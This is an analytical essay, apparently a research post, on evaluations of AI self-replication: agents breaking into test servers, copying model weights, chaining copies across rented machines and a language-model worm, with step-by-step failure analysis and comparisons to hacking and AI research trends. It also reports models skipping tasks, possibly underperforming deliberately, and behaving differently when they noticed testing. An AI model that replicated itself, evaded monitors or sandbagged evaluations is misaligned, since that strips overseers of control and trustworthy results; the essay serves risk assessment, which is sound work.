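| Getting weights past realistic defences (AI Security Institute) | Outside barrier; understanding someone else's system | Yes, for cyber attacks generally |
| Setting up lasting copies from scratch (AI Security Institute) | Code generation, planning, understanding its own software | Yes, for most long tasks |
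| Knowing what a copy needs in order to run (Pan and colleagues) | Understanding its own software | Very little |
| Stopping early or handing in incomplete work (AI Security Institute) | Planning and execution, or unwillingness | Yes, if lack of skill was the cause |

The identity check is the clearest case of an outside barrier. Models often tried to draw the identity card with simple graphics code, and the results were too crude to pass. The institute expected later models to do much better because better image generators had come out since its tests.

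The institute's models struggled to make lasting copies, even though weaker models at Fudan made working ones. Differences between the tests explain most of this apparent contradiction. The Fudan agents had scripts to start the copy, and the copy only had to answer a greeting at the end of the trial, whereas the institute required reliable deployments built from scratch. To build one, an agent must write code that survives faults, plan for a machine restarting, and know how its own parts depend on each other. This is the only failure in the table that clearly involves all three skills, so it is the best evidence here that the capabilities arrive together.

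Models may have scored lower on some tasks because they were unwilling to do them. The institute saw models skip important parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious. It later searched more than 2,700 test transcripts for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. An automated monitor found no model reasoning about doing so, which makes deliberate failure a less likely explanation for the results. However, the monitor could only read what the models wrote down, and a few models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently.

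### From 5% to 60%

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5% on replication evaluations, and by the summer of 2025 two models had passed 60%. These figures cover only 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. Transformer's news report *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* repeated them without mentioning this limitation.

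The 60% figure isn't directly comparable with the April result of 15 families out of 20. It covers fewer evaluations, and it seems to be an average over all attempts, since AISI normally ran each task ten times for each model. That would make it stricter than pass@10. It would also mean that a typical attempt, not just the best of ten, had become much more likely to succeed.

An average can hide a weak step. Suppose a model succeeds 75% of the time in three of the four areas and 15% of the time in the fourth, for an average of 60%. If it must succeed once in each area and the results are independent, it will complete the sequence only 6% of the time. A model that succeeds 60% of the time in every area has the same average but would complete the sequence 13% of the time. Actual scores were also uneven in the third quarter of 2025, when the five best models did well at obtaining money and computing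 power but struggled to install copies and keep access to the new machines.

AISI thought models were unlikely to replicate successfully under real conditions. RepliBench's tasks are simplified, and a real agent would also have to avoid detection. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean a model would try to replicate without being told to.

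AISI's latest published RepliBench results appear to be from the third quarter of 2025, so they predate every model released in 2026. That year, Palisade and Anthropic tested the whole chain of replication steps, and Zhou and Freeman found that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete a simplified version of it.

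## What happened when the whole replication chain was tested?

Agents completed a whole replication chain in three sets of tests in 2026. In May, Air and colleagues had ten models attack deliberately weak web servers and install a working model on them. In June, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) described a worm that used a language model to spread through an isolated network. In October, Zhou and Freeman tested agents that moved between simulated consumer devices.

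No group made every part of the chain hard, and they differed in which parts they made easy.

| | Air and colleagues | Guan and colleagues | Zhou and Freeman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | One weakness per server, no defences | 33 machines with common weaknesses | No break-in needed |
| Installing the copy | Agent chose the method | Harness supplied ready-made tools | Agent moved the files and started the model |
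| What ran on the new machine | Qwen models installed themselves; Claude and GPT installed Qwen | The agent's software, plus the model where the machine could run it | A smaller model than the one in charge |
| Best or average result | 81% of runs for the best model | 62% of machines on average | All 8 machines in 4 of 5 trials |

### Ten models against weak servers

In most of the runs by Air and colleagues, the agent worked in one container and its target was another on the same server. The target ran a web application with a single weakness. The researchers named the target in the prompt and told the agent to take it over and get a model running there, but the agent had to find the weakness itself.

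The researchers tracked eight milestones. The first four covered entry: finding the application, obtaining login details, logging in, and gaining full control of the machine. The other four covered deployment: locating the model's files, copying the weights across, starting the program that serves the model, and getting an answer from it. A run succeeded if the copied model answered, whether or not it could make another copy.

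These are the results for the first target, leaving out refusals:

| Model | Full control of target | Weights copied | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 of 36 runs | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 of 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 35 of 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 45 of 47 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 77 of 85 | 22 | 0 |
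| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 34 of 36 | 29 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 9 of 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30 of 47 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 25 of 31 | 4 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 48 | 27 | 16 (33%) |

Excluding refusals makes a large difference to the success rates of some models. If refusals count as failures, Opus 4.6 succeeded in about 72% of runs, GPT-5.4 in 15% and Qwen3.5-122B in 7%. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time on the first target, never on the second, and 78% of the time in the third round, which the researchers attributed partly to the target's name. The figures that exclude refusals better indicate what a determined person could do with these models, since rewording the prompt was often enough to get a Qwen model to cooperate.

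The Claude and GPT agents installed Qwen3.5-122B, so an Opus 4.6 agent that succeeded left behind a much less capable agent than itself. That agent would have had roughly a 19% chance of succeeding at the next attempt, compared with 81% for Opus 4.6.

Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both reached 33%, and Air and colleagues say that Qwen3.6-27B matches GPT-5.4. But the two models had different tasks, so their equal totals don't show that they are equally skilled. GPT-5.4 got full control in 94% of runs, compared with 58% for Qwen3.6-27B, but then had to install a model of about 119 gigabytes. Qwen3.6-27B installed its own smaller model, and its harness let it hand that work to a second agent.

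### Entry and deployment

Opus 4 took over the target every time but almost never got a copy working. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, took over the target about as often and usually got a copy working.

This is some evidence against the hypothesis that replication comes first because installing an open-weight model is a documented routine. On these servers, the closed models could break in well before they could install anything reliably. The order might reverse on a well-defended network, where an agent that can install a model may be unable to break in. All six closed models got full control in at least 90% of runs, so the target was too easy to show whether their hacking was improving at the same time as their installation skills.

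The success rate rose from 16% for Opus 4.5 to 81% for Opus 4.6 in about three months, mostly because Opus 4.6 was better at the last step. Opus 4.5 started the serving program in 26 runs but got an answer from the model in only 6 of them. Opus 4.6 started it in 34 and got an answer in 29. If Opus 4.5 had been as good as Opus 4.6 at this step, its overall success rate would have been about 60%.

In the previous upgrade, from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the share of runs in which the agent copied the weights rose from 22% to 86%. Yet working copies rose only from 2 to 6, a difference that could be due to chance. The final success rate alone would therefore show almost no change in late 2025 and then a sharp rise in early 2026.

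### Why runs failed

Qwen3.5-122B shows where a chain loses its runs. The open-weight agents had an extra step between entry and deployment, because the first agent had to launch a second one to do the copying. Multiplying the success rates for each step in order gives:

0.96 × 0.76 × 0.91 × 0.97 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 1 × 1 ≈ 0.19

The first four numbers are the entry milestones, the 0.50 is the handover, and the last four are the deployment milestones. Each rate counts only the runs that reached the previous step, so the product must equal the overall success rate of 19%. The product therefore doesn't test whether the steps fail independently, but the individual rates show where runs failed. Of the 38 failed runs, 17 ended before the agent had full control, 15 ended without a second agent starting, and 6 ended while the second agent was looking for the files or copying them. If the handover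 had always worked and the later rates had stayed the same, the model would have succeeded 38% of the time.

The handover therefore accounts for most of the drop between taking over the target and finding the model's files. Only three runs failed because a second agent couldn't find the files, which is little evidence that the model misunderstood its own software. The first agent had instructions not to stop until it had launched the second, so the handover failures look more like poor execution.

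Air and colleagues write that when a run failed after the second agent had started, the cause was typically a full context window or a file transfer that timed out, rather than a limit in the model's capability. For Qwen3.5-122B, this explanation can cover at most 6 of the 38 failures. In the 17 early failures, the model mostly failed to obtain login details, which takes hacking skill.

Whether a timeout is a failure of skill is also debatable. Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 each located the model's files in 35 runs, but Opus 4 copied them in only 8 and Opus 4.6 in all 35, even though the files and procedure were the same. An experienced engineer would start a 119-gigabyte transfer in the background and check on it later, and a better model can presumably learn to do this too. A full context is more of an external limit, though an agent can fill its context more slowly by printing less unnecessary output,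 and a harness can divide the work.

Some runs failed later still, when the model had to start the serving program. GPT-5 copied the weights in 20 runs but never got the program started, and GPT-5.1 managed it once in 22 runs. Lack of skill is a likelier explanation than a time limit, because GPT-5.4 got past this step in 12 of 29 runs. The step is ordinary system administration, such as installing compatible software and fitting the model into the available memory. It involves little hacking and is much like the long, fiddly jobs that companies want agents to do.

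### Copies that made copies

Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could replicate. They saved the state of a machine on which an agent had installed Qwen3.5-122B, started a new run from there against a different target, and then repeated the process for a third round. The success rate was 19% in the first round, 9% in the second and 6% in the third. At these rates, about one run in a thousand would get through all three rounds without retries.

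The copies broke in at least as well as the original. Full control rose from 64% of runs in the first round to 94% and 96% in the next two, although the targets differed, so the copies needn't have been any better at hacking. But among runs that gained full control, the share ending in a working copy fell from 30% to 9% and then 7%, possibly because each agent arranged its files and start-up scripts in its own way and the next agent had to work out that arrangement. If so, this difficulty is specific to replication, and a model could be excellent at hacking but unable to deal with it.

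The researchers then tried an uninterrupted chain outside the containers. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with a single prompt. The agent broke into the second machine, installed a copy of itself there and passed on the prompt. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. Each target had a different weakness, and no human stepped in. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and the last copy was ready to continue when the researchers stopped the experiment.

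This proves that such a chain is possible, but not that it is reliable. If each copy had the 33% success rate from the first target, three in a row would succeed about once in 27 attempts. The researchers also gave every target a suitable graphics processor and set up every machine so that the next target was at a known address. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck to replication outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with such processors, which they didn't test at scale.

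### A worm that looked for its own targets

The worm built by Guan and colleagues did have to explore. They released it 15 times in an isolated network of 33 Linux servers, Windows computers and internet-connected devices, and let it run for seven days each time without human help. On average, it gained a high level of control over 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The longest line of descent reached seven generations.

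Clark, in his AI research newsletter *Import AI 467*, gives success rates for three stages: about 80% for detecting a weakness, about 53% for exploiting it, and 88% for replicating afterwards. Multiplying these gives about 37% for the whole chain. The worm still reached 62% of the network, probably because Clark's rates describe single attempts and one copy could infect a machine that another had failed to infect. But if attempts were independent, five at 37% each would infect about 90% of the machines. A week is enough time for many attempts, so the worm's copies probably shared some limitations that kept all of them from infecting certain machines.

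In the worm test, breaking in was harder than copying, the opposite of what Air and colleagues found with Claude and GPT. Much of the difference comes from test design, because the worm's harness included tools for the replication steps and the model didn't have to work them out. The worm's 88% figure therefore partly reflects the researchers' engineering. Neither study can establish whether hacking or copying is harder for AI in general, because that depends on how well the target is defended and how much of the installation is already automated.

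The worm experiment also used a looser definition of a copy. On machines with a suitable graphics processor, the worm installed both the language model and the agent's software. On weaker machines it installed only the software, which sent its prompts to a model on another infected machine. Such a copy can't run alone, but the infected network as a whole needed no model from an AI company. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a worm of this kind might keep running after its creator had gone, if it were spread out enough. The paper describes the experiment as better evidence of adaptation than of stealth, which the researchers deliberately did not try to improve.

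The evidence that the worm adapted is fairly strong. During the run, it read published security advisories and used them to exploit three weaknesses that became public in 2026, after the model's training data ended. An ordinary worm could have exploited them only if its author had updated it.

This is surprising because the model is modest. According to Clark, it dates from 2025 and fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Guan and colleagues say that models this size commonly retry attacks that have already failed, forget login details they found earlier, and write code with errors in it. They hypothesise that such models reason well enough but lack information, so their harness recorded what the agent had discovered and gave it technical facts when it needed them.

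If they are right, a model that fails a replication test at release could pass a year later with the same weights, once somebody writes a better harness. The date a capability arrives would then depend on both the models and software that anyone can improve. This would also weaken the case that the two capabilities arrive together, since a harness built for replication need not make the same model any better at AI research.

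### Anthropic's tests on consumer hardware

Zhou and Freeman asked whether replication needs data-centre processors. They deliberately left out the break-in. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) ("Anthropic warns") that earlier work had already shown that small models could exploit weaknesses, and that the harder problem was setting up a working AI system on an unfamiliar device.

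The test of the full sequence used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and let the agent in without a password. GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. With so few trials, a model that completes the sequence only half the time would still have about a one-in-five chance of completing it at least four times.

Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model tested that completed the evaluation. The others had a way to ask a larger model for help, but Tom's Hardware says they couldn't use it meaningfully. It seems that a small agent can be able to do most of the individual steps but still be unable to recognise that it is stuck and describe the problem usefully.

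GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and was far too big to run on the simulated devices. It ran on a separate server, and shutting that server down would have stopped the spread. The Llama models that GLM-5.2 installed could hardly have continued the spread by themselves, since newer small models had failed the same test.

A second experiment tested installation alone, using a model small enough to plausibly be copied from machine to machine. Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware, including Apple computers, small Nvidia boards and AI processors from Google and AMD. *Anthropic предупреждает* also reports that when each generation of agents left notes for the next about what had and hadn't worked, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to 84% in later ones, with no change to its weights. This fits the idea that small models often lack information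 more than reasoning ability, and it means a population of copies could get better at installing itself without any training.

The third experiment tested speed. The researchers ran Gemma4-26B, a model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about 34,000 a day. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic estimates that setting up a model on a new device would take an agent on such boxes 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma4-26B. The three copies that Qwen3.6-27B made on rented data-centre processors took less than three hours in total.

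Tom's Hardware doubts that this is much of a threat. It calculates that infecting two million devices, the size of an existing network of hijacked machines called Kimwolf, would take about 6,300 years of agent time even at 28 hours per device. But the agents would work in parallel, so a population that started with one infected device and doubled every three days would pass two million in about nine weeks if nothing slowed it.

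Its other objection, about computing power, is stronger. Anthropic itself estimates that the whole fleet would have about as much as 40 Nvidia H100 processors, or five typical AI servers. Such a network would be hard to switch off, but its agents couldn't do much reasoning. Agents might therefore be able to replicate across cheap devices without having much other dangerous autonomy. Anyone who controlled them could still use the devices for the attacks that hijacked machines already carry out.

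### The projection for small models

None of Anthropic's experiments had one small model carry out the whole chain. Zhou and Freeman's forecast that small models will be good enough by the end of 2026 assumes the models keep improving at their historical rate.

The original projection is that small models will match the capability level at which GLM-5.2 passed a simplified test, with small models that can actually replicate possible "soon after". Some reports overstated this, such as The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, which says small models will be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year. According to *Anthropic предупреждает*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, forecasting that a swarm of such replicators could be ready in 6 to 12 months.

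The projection uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI capability from the research group Epoch AI, which is a reasonable basis if replication depends mainly on general ability. But the tests by Air and colleagues show that success can depend heavily on one step, and a small model could match GLM-5.2's score on the index and still fail at that step. But a better harness could let small models pass sooner than projected.

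Tests by Air and colleagues provide some direct evidence of rapid improvement. They included Qwen3.5-35B and its successor Qwen3.6-35B, which has the same number of parameters. The older model gained full control of the target in 36% of runs and the newer one in 81%, which is too large a difference to be chance. The older model made no working copies in 25 runs, while the newer one made 4 in 31. If the two models were equally good at replicating, a result this favourable to the newer one would still occur about one time in twelve, so the improvement in replication itself is less certain.

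In one sense, a small model had replicated before Anthropic made its projection. By May, Qwen3.6-27B, which is in the 30-billion-parameter class, had broken into servers, installed its own weights and continued from the copies. But it ran on data-centre processors with at least 80 gigabytes of memory, while each television box had 4. It also had to make only one copy per machine in a line of three, and the next target's address was always known. It is still unclear whether a model that small can complete Anthropic's longer sequence, and whether one that can will run fast enough on cheap hardware to be useful.

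In mid-November 2026 the deadline was still several weeks away. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index. Claude Fable 5.2 is one of the most capable closed models, so we can't infer from its score whether small models are on schedule. It would settle that question if a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer completed the eight-machine test without help from GLM-5.2.

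## Do replication, hacking, long tasks and AI research improve together?

AI models have become better at replication, hacking, long tasks and AI research since 2023, and models that are good at one are usually good at the others. But models released within weeks of each other can differ widely in how well they replicate, and a model's hacking can be months ahead of its general ability. The evidence is consistent with all four depending on a shared general ability and some skills specific to each.

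### How to test for a link

Because newer models are better at almost everything, evaluators who want to know whether replication and hacking are linked have to test the same models on both and then remove the effect of release date. The usual tool is partial correlation. If *r* is the correlation between the two abilities, and *a* and *b* are their correlations with release date, the correlation that remains is

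(*r* − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

Suppose replication and hacking ability correlate at 0.85, and each correlates with a model's release date at 0.9. After controlling for release date, the correlation between them is only 0.21, so release date accounts for nearly all of the original correlation.

A correlation that remains after this step could still be due to general ability, since some models are better overall than others of the same age. General ability should also be removed when testing whether training a model to hack also teaches it to replicate, but not when predicting whether two capabilities will arrive at about the same time, because a rise in general ability would bring both closer.

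Either test would need about 30 models to reliably detect a remaining correlation of 0.5, but Air and colleagues tested ten. Also, not every model has a published score on every ability. For example, METR skips some releases because of limited capacity, according to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### Time horizons beside replication rates

For four of the models that Air and colleagues tested, replication rates can be compared with METR's 50% time horizons. The first three horizons come from METR (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks in January. The intervals show the plausible range of the true replication rate, given the number of runs.

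| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Runs ending in a working copy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 minutes | 6% | 2–18% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 0% | 0–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 16% | 8–31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 81% | 65–90% |

The two measures rank the four models in the same order, except that Opus 4 and GPT-5 swap places. This is only weak evidence that the abilities are linked. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, and four of those rankings would match the time horizons at least this well, so two unrelated abilities would agree this closely one time in six. The models' time horizons also follow their order of release, so release date predicts the replication ranking as well as time horizon does.

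GPT-5 has twice the horizon of Opus 4 but made no copies in 47 runs, compared with 2 in 36 for Opus 4. This apparent exception could easily be due to chance, so the table can neither establish nor rule out a link between long tasks and replication.

It does show that replication doesn't rise in proportion to the horizon. Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 the horizon roughly tripled, and the replication rate rose by about ten percentage points. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 the horizon grew less, yet the replication rate rose by 65 points. Steady progress can produce a jump like this when a task requires a chain of steps, but most of this jump came from one step, getting an answer from the installed model.

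### How reliable are the horizons?

METR corrected its calculations in March 2026, which lowered its estimates for recent models. Of the four figures in the table, only the one for Opus 4.6 includes this correction. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file in October, including a corrected horizon of about 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5. With corrected figures for both models, the horizon grew by a factor of about 2.4 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, close to the factor of 2.25 in the table.

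The uncertainty in each horizon is a bigger problem. In the corrected data, the 95% interval runs from 2.7 to 10.4 hours for Opus 4.5 and from 5.3 to 60.6 hours for Opus 4.6. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR needs some tasks a model can't do to estimate its horizon precisely, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. The two intervals overlap, but because both models attempted the same tasks, METR can probably be more confident about which horizon is longer than about the length of either.

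The choice of tasks can also change the measured gap between two models a good deal. When METR moved to its larger task set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for Opus 4.5 by only 11%, though neither model had changed.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines another weak point, METR's estimates of how long tasks take skilled humans. METR averages the times of successful human attempts at a task and treats the result as exact. Including failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The author is pseudonymous and AI wrote nearly all of the code, but the problem is real, because people who failed a task would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded.

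Even if time horizons were measured exactly, equal increases in them would not always reflect equal increases in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This problem doesn't spoil the comparison in the table, because all four models have horizons above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises fairly evenly, but it would if the table included models from 2023.

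### Models of the same age

Comparing two models released at about the same time controls for release date, and Air and colleagues tested two such pairs. All four models used the same harness and installed the same Qwen model.

| Released | Model | Full control of the target | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 16% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 91% | 0% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 81% |
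| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 94% | 33% |

In both pairs the models broke in about equally often, but the Claude model made far more working copies. Both gaps in copying are too large to be due to chance, so something other than age and basic hacking skill must affect replication. It might be waiting long enough for slow file transfers, knowledge of the software that serves models, or a better fit with the harness. These results show that a high success rate at breaking into weak servers is a poor guide to whether a model can install anything on them. They don't prove that hacking and replication are separate skills, because a harder target could have revealed differences in hacking too.

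### Is there one general ability?

Researchers use factor analysis and related methods to look for a few underlying abilities that could explain many models' scores on many tests. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a few dimensions account for most of the variation in language models' benchmark scores, with one general dimension much larger than the rest. *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) found that many benchmarks meant to measure safety largely track general capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this correlation between benchmarks to combine many of them into one number.

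A common factor this strong makes it likely that a model which is well ahead of its predecessors overall will also be ahead at replication, hacking and research. It doesn't mean that the three become possible at the same time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a model that makes the difference clear. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), each AI model has a single capability level θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

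*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − δ))

Two abilities can be perfectly correlated and still arrive any length of time apart. On CAISI's published scale, for example, a rise of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model with an even chance at one task would have odds of one to ten, or about a 9% chance, at a task 400 points harder. If new models gained 400 points a year, they would reach an even chance on the harder task a year after the easier one, even though a single ability determines both success rates and they always rise together.

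The variation that the common factor doesn't explain adds to the gap. Suppose general ability accounts for 80% of the variation in each of replication and hacking, and the rest is unrelated. The two would correlate at 0.8. If scores follow a bell curve, only a little over half of the models in the top tenth for hacking would also be in the top tenth for replication. An evaluator who tested only for hacking would miss many of the best replicators.

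The Fudan group's study is the best direct evidence on replication, because it tested 32 models from roughly the same period. Replication rates correlated with LiveBench scores at about 0.7, which suggests that general ability explained about half of the variation in those rates (0.7² is 0.49). With only ten trials per model, luck must account for some of the other half. The true share due to general ability could therefore be higher, but skills specific to replication could still explain much of the variation.

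### What GLM-5.2's scores add

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that completed Anthropic's eight-machine replication test, gives an idea of how uneven one model's capabilities can be. CAISI found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its hacking similar to that of Opus 4.6, released two months later. CAISI calculated the two rankings separately, using 15 benchmarks and 35 models for the overall one.

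Two months is a small gap. It is roughly what one would expect if general ability does most of the work and specific training shifts a model slightly ahead or behind in each field. Single tests differ by much more than the combined rankings:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning known flaws in a browser's code into attacks | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
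| Difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Fixing reported faults in software | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are nearly level at building attacks, but GPT-5.5 is 22 percentage points ahead on the puzzles. In the two software tests, GPT-5.5 is well ahead at rewriting programs, while Opus 4.8 is ahead at fixing faults. Hacking and software engineering are evidently not single skills, so a claim that replication arrives "with hacking" may be true of only some kinds of hacking.

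Some of this unevenness comes from the tests. CAISI wrote the rewriting test and has kept it private, whereas the faults come from public projects whose fixes a model may have seen in training. GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the earlier Opus 4.6 on the private test.

### Entry without deployment, and deployment without hard exploitation

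In the tests by Air and colleagues, GPT-5 and Opus 4 could take over the target but hardly ever got a model running on it. GLM-5.2 seems to have the opposite weakness. It spread through Anthropic's simulated devices, where it didn't have to break in, but scored only 21.4% on CAISI's attack-building test, little more than a third of Mythos Preview's score. A model with limited ability to attack well-made software can apparently still spread through machines that are open to it.

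However, "limited" here only means worse than the best closed models. In CAISI's ranking, GLM-5.2 hacks about as well as Opus 4.6, which made working copies in 81% of runs. Both models replicated in easy conditions, and both were far from the best at hard attacks. A single general ability would produce this pattern if replicating in easy conditions takes less of it than hard attacks do. GPT-5's failure is harder to explain this way, because a system that completes half of METR's three-and-a-half-hour tasks should be able to install a model on a machine it already controls. But Air and colleagues don't say how long the installation would take an experienced engineer, so the comparison is only suggestive.

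Running GLM-5.2 on the servers used by Air and colleagues, with the harness they used for Claude and GPT, would help to show whether general ability or hacking ability determines replication. If general ability does, GLM-5.2 should perform like GPT-5.2, which came out between GPT-5.1 (0%) and GPT-5.4 (33%). If hacking ability does, GLM-5.2 should come closer to Opus 4.6. A result far outside both ranges would suggest that replication depends on something else.

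### How fast is each ability growing?

| Ability | Measure | Growth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | METR's 50% time horizon | Doubles about every 131 days since 2023 | Most tasks are easy to check |
| Hacking | Length of cyber tasks, AI Security Institute | Doubled about every eight months, as of December 2025 | No models from 2026 |
| Replication | Working copies by Claude Opus models | 6% to 81% in nine months | One weak server |
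| Research tasks at OpenAI | Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% to 46%, March to October 2026 | OpenAI's own estimate |
| AI research at Anthropic | Share that Claude "leads" | Under 1% to 26%, February to August 2026 | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |

METR's doubling time is the most reliable of these figures. It was 165 days on the older tasks and 131 on the larger set, and ErnestScribbler's reanalysis never changed it by more than 10%. An error that makes every horizon too short by the same proportion wouldn't affect the doubling time, but one that affects only the longer tasks would. Using more skilled people on the harder tasks could cause such an error, and ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had done this.

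In its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

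The first two rows imply that models' time horizons grow almost sevenfold in a year on METR's tasks and not quite threefold on cyber tasks. That difference, which would leave hacking steadily further behind, probably hasn't continued, since the institute's figure predates every model released in 2026, including Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the strongest at hacking in CAISI's tests.

The percentages in the other rows can't be compared with doubling times, because a success rate can't exceed 100% and has to level off even if the underlying ability keeps improving. The replication rate for Opus, for example, can't double again. A harder target would also have given a different curve. Even similar growth rates would be weak evidence of a link, because the same companies, hardware and training methods drive all of these abilities.

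### Reliability on real research tasks

The row on OpenAI's research tasks comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports. Its agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours also rose, from 13% in March to 35% in October. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 also got stuck on serving when they tried to replicate, although they only had to start existing software, which is much easier than writing it.

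OpenAI's figures allow a rough comparison with METR's. If tasks in the two groups typically take three and six hours respectively, a METR-style curve gives a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. That is a doubling time of about five months, close to METR's, but the horizons are much shorter. METR's corrected horizon for Opus 4.6, a model from February, is about 12 hours.

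The same curves put the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 17 minutes in October. Each curve is based on only two points, and both values are far below the shortest tasks in the data, so they are very uncertain. But METR's data show a similar pattern. In the values Metavert lists, the 50% horizon more than doubled between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon only rose from 49 to 70 minutes. Agents' ability to complete long tasks some of the time is improving much faster than their reliability.

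Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work than benchmarks and forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend or the AI 2027 forecast would predict. He seems right at that level of reliability. At 50% success the gap is also large, but the calculation above doesn't suggest that it is widening much.

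Replication tolerates failure better than research does, so the 50% horizon is the better guide to replication and the 80% horizon is the better guide to unsupervised research. Replication could therefore become practical sooner than unsupervised research, even if the tasks in each take a person equally long.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

There was little independent evidence that AI was making AI research much faster until METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

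Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic hasn't put the brakes on AI") reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If the causes add up, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

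Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people using Anthropic's best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. Even if accurate, they could be consistent with a doubling for the company as a whole. If AI made half the work 12 times faster and left the other half alone, the overall speed-up would be about 1.8 times. Making the first half infinitely fast would only raise that to 2. Under this assumption, much more acceleration would require AI to take over kinds of work that people still do.

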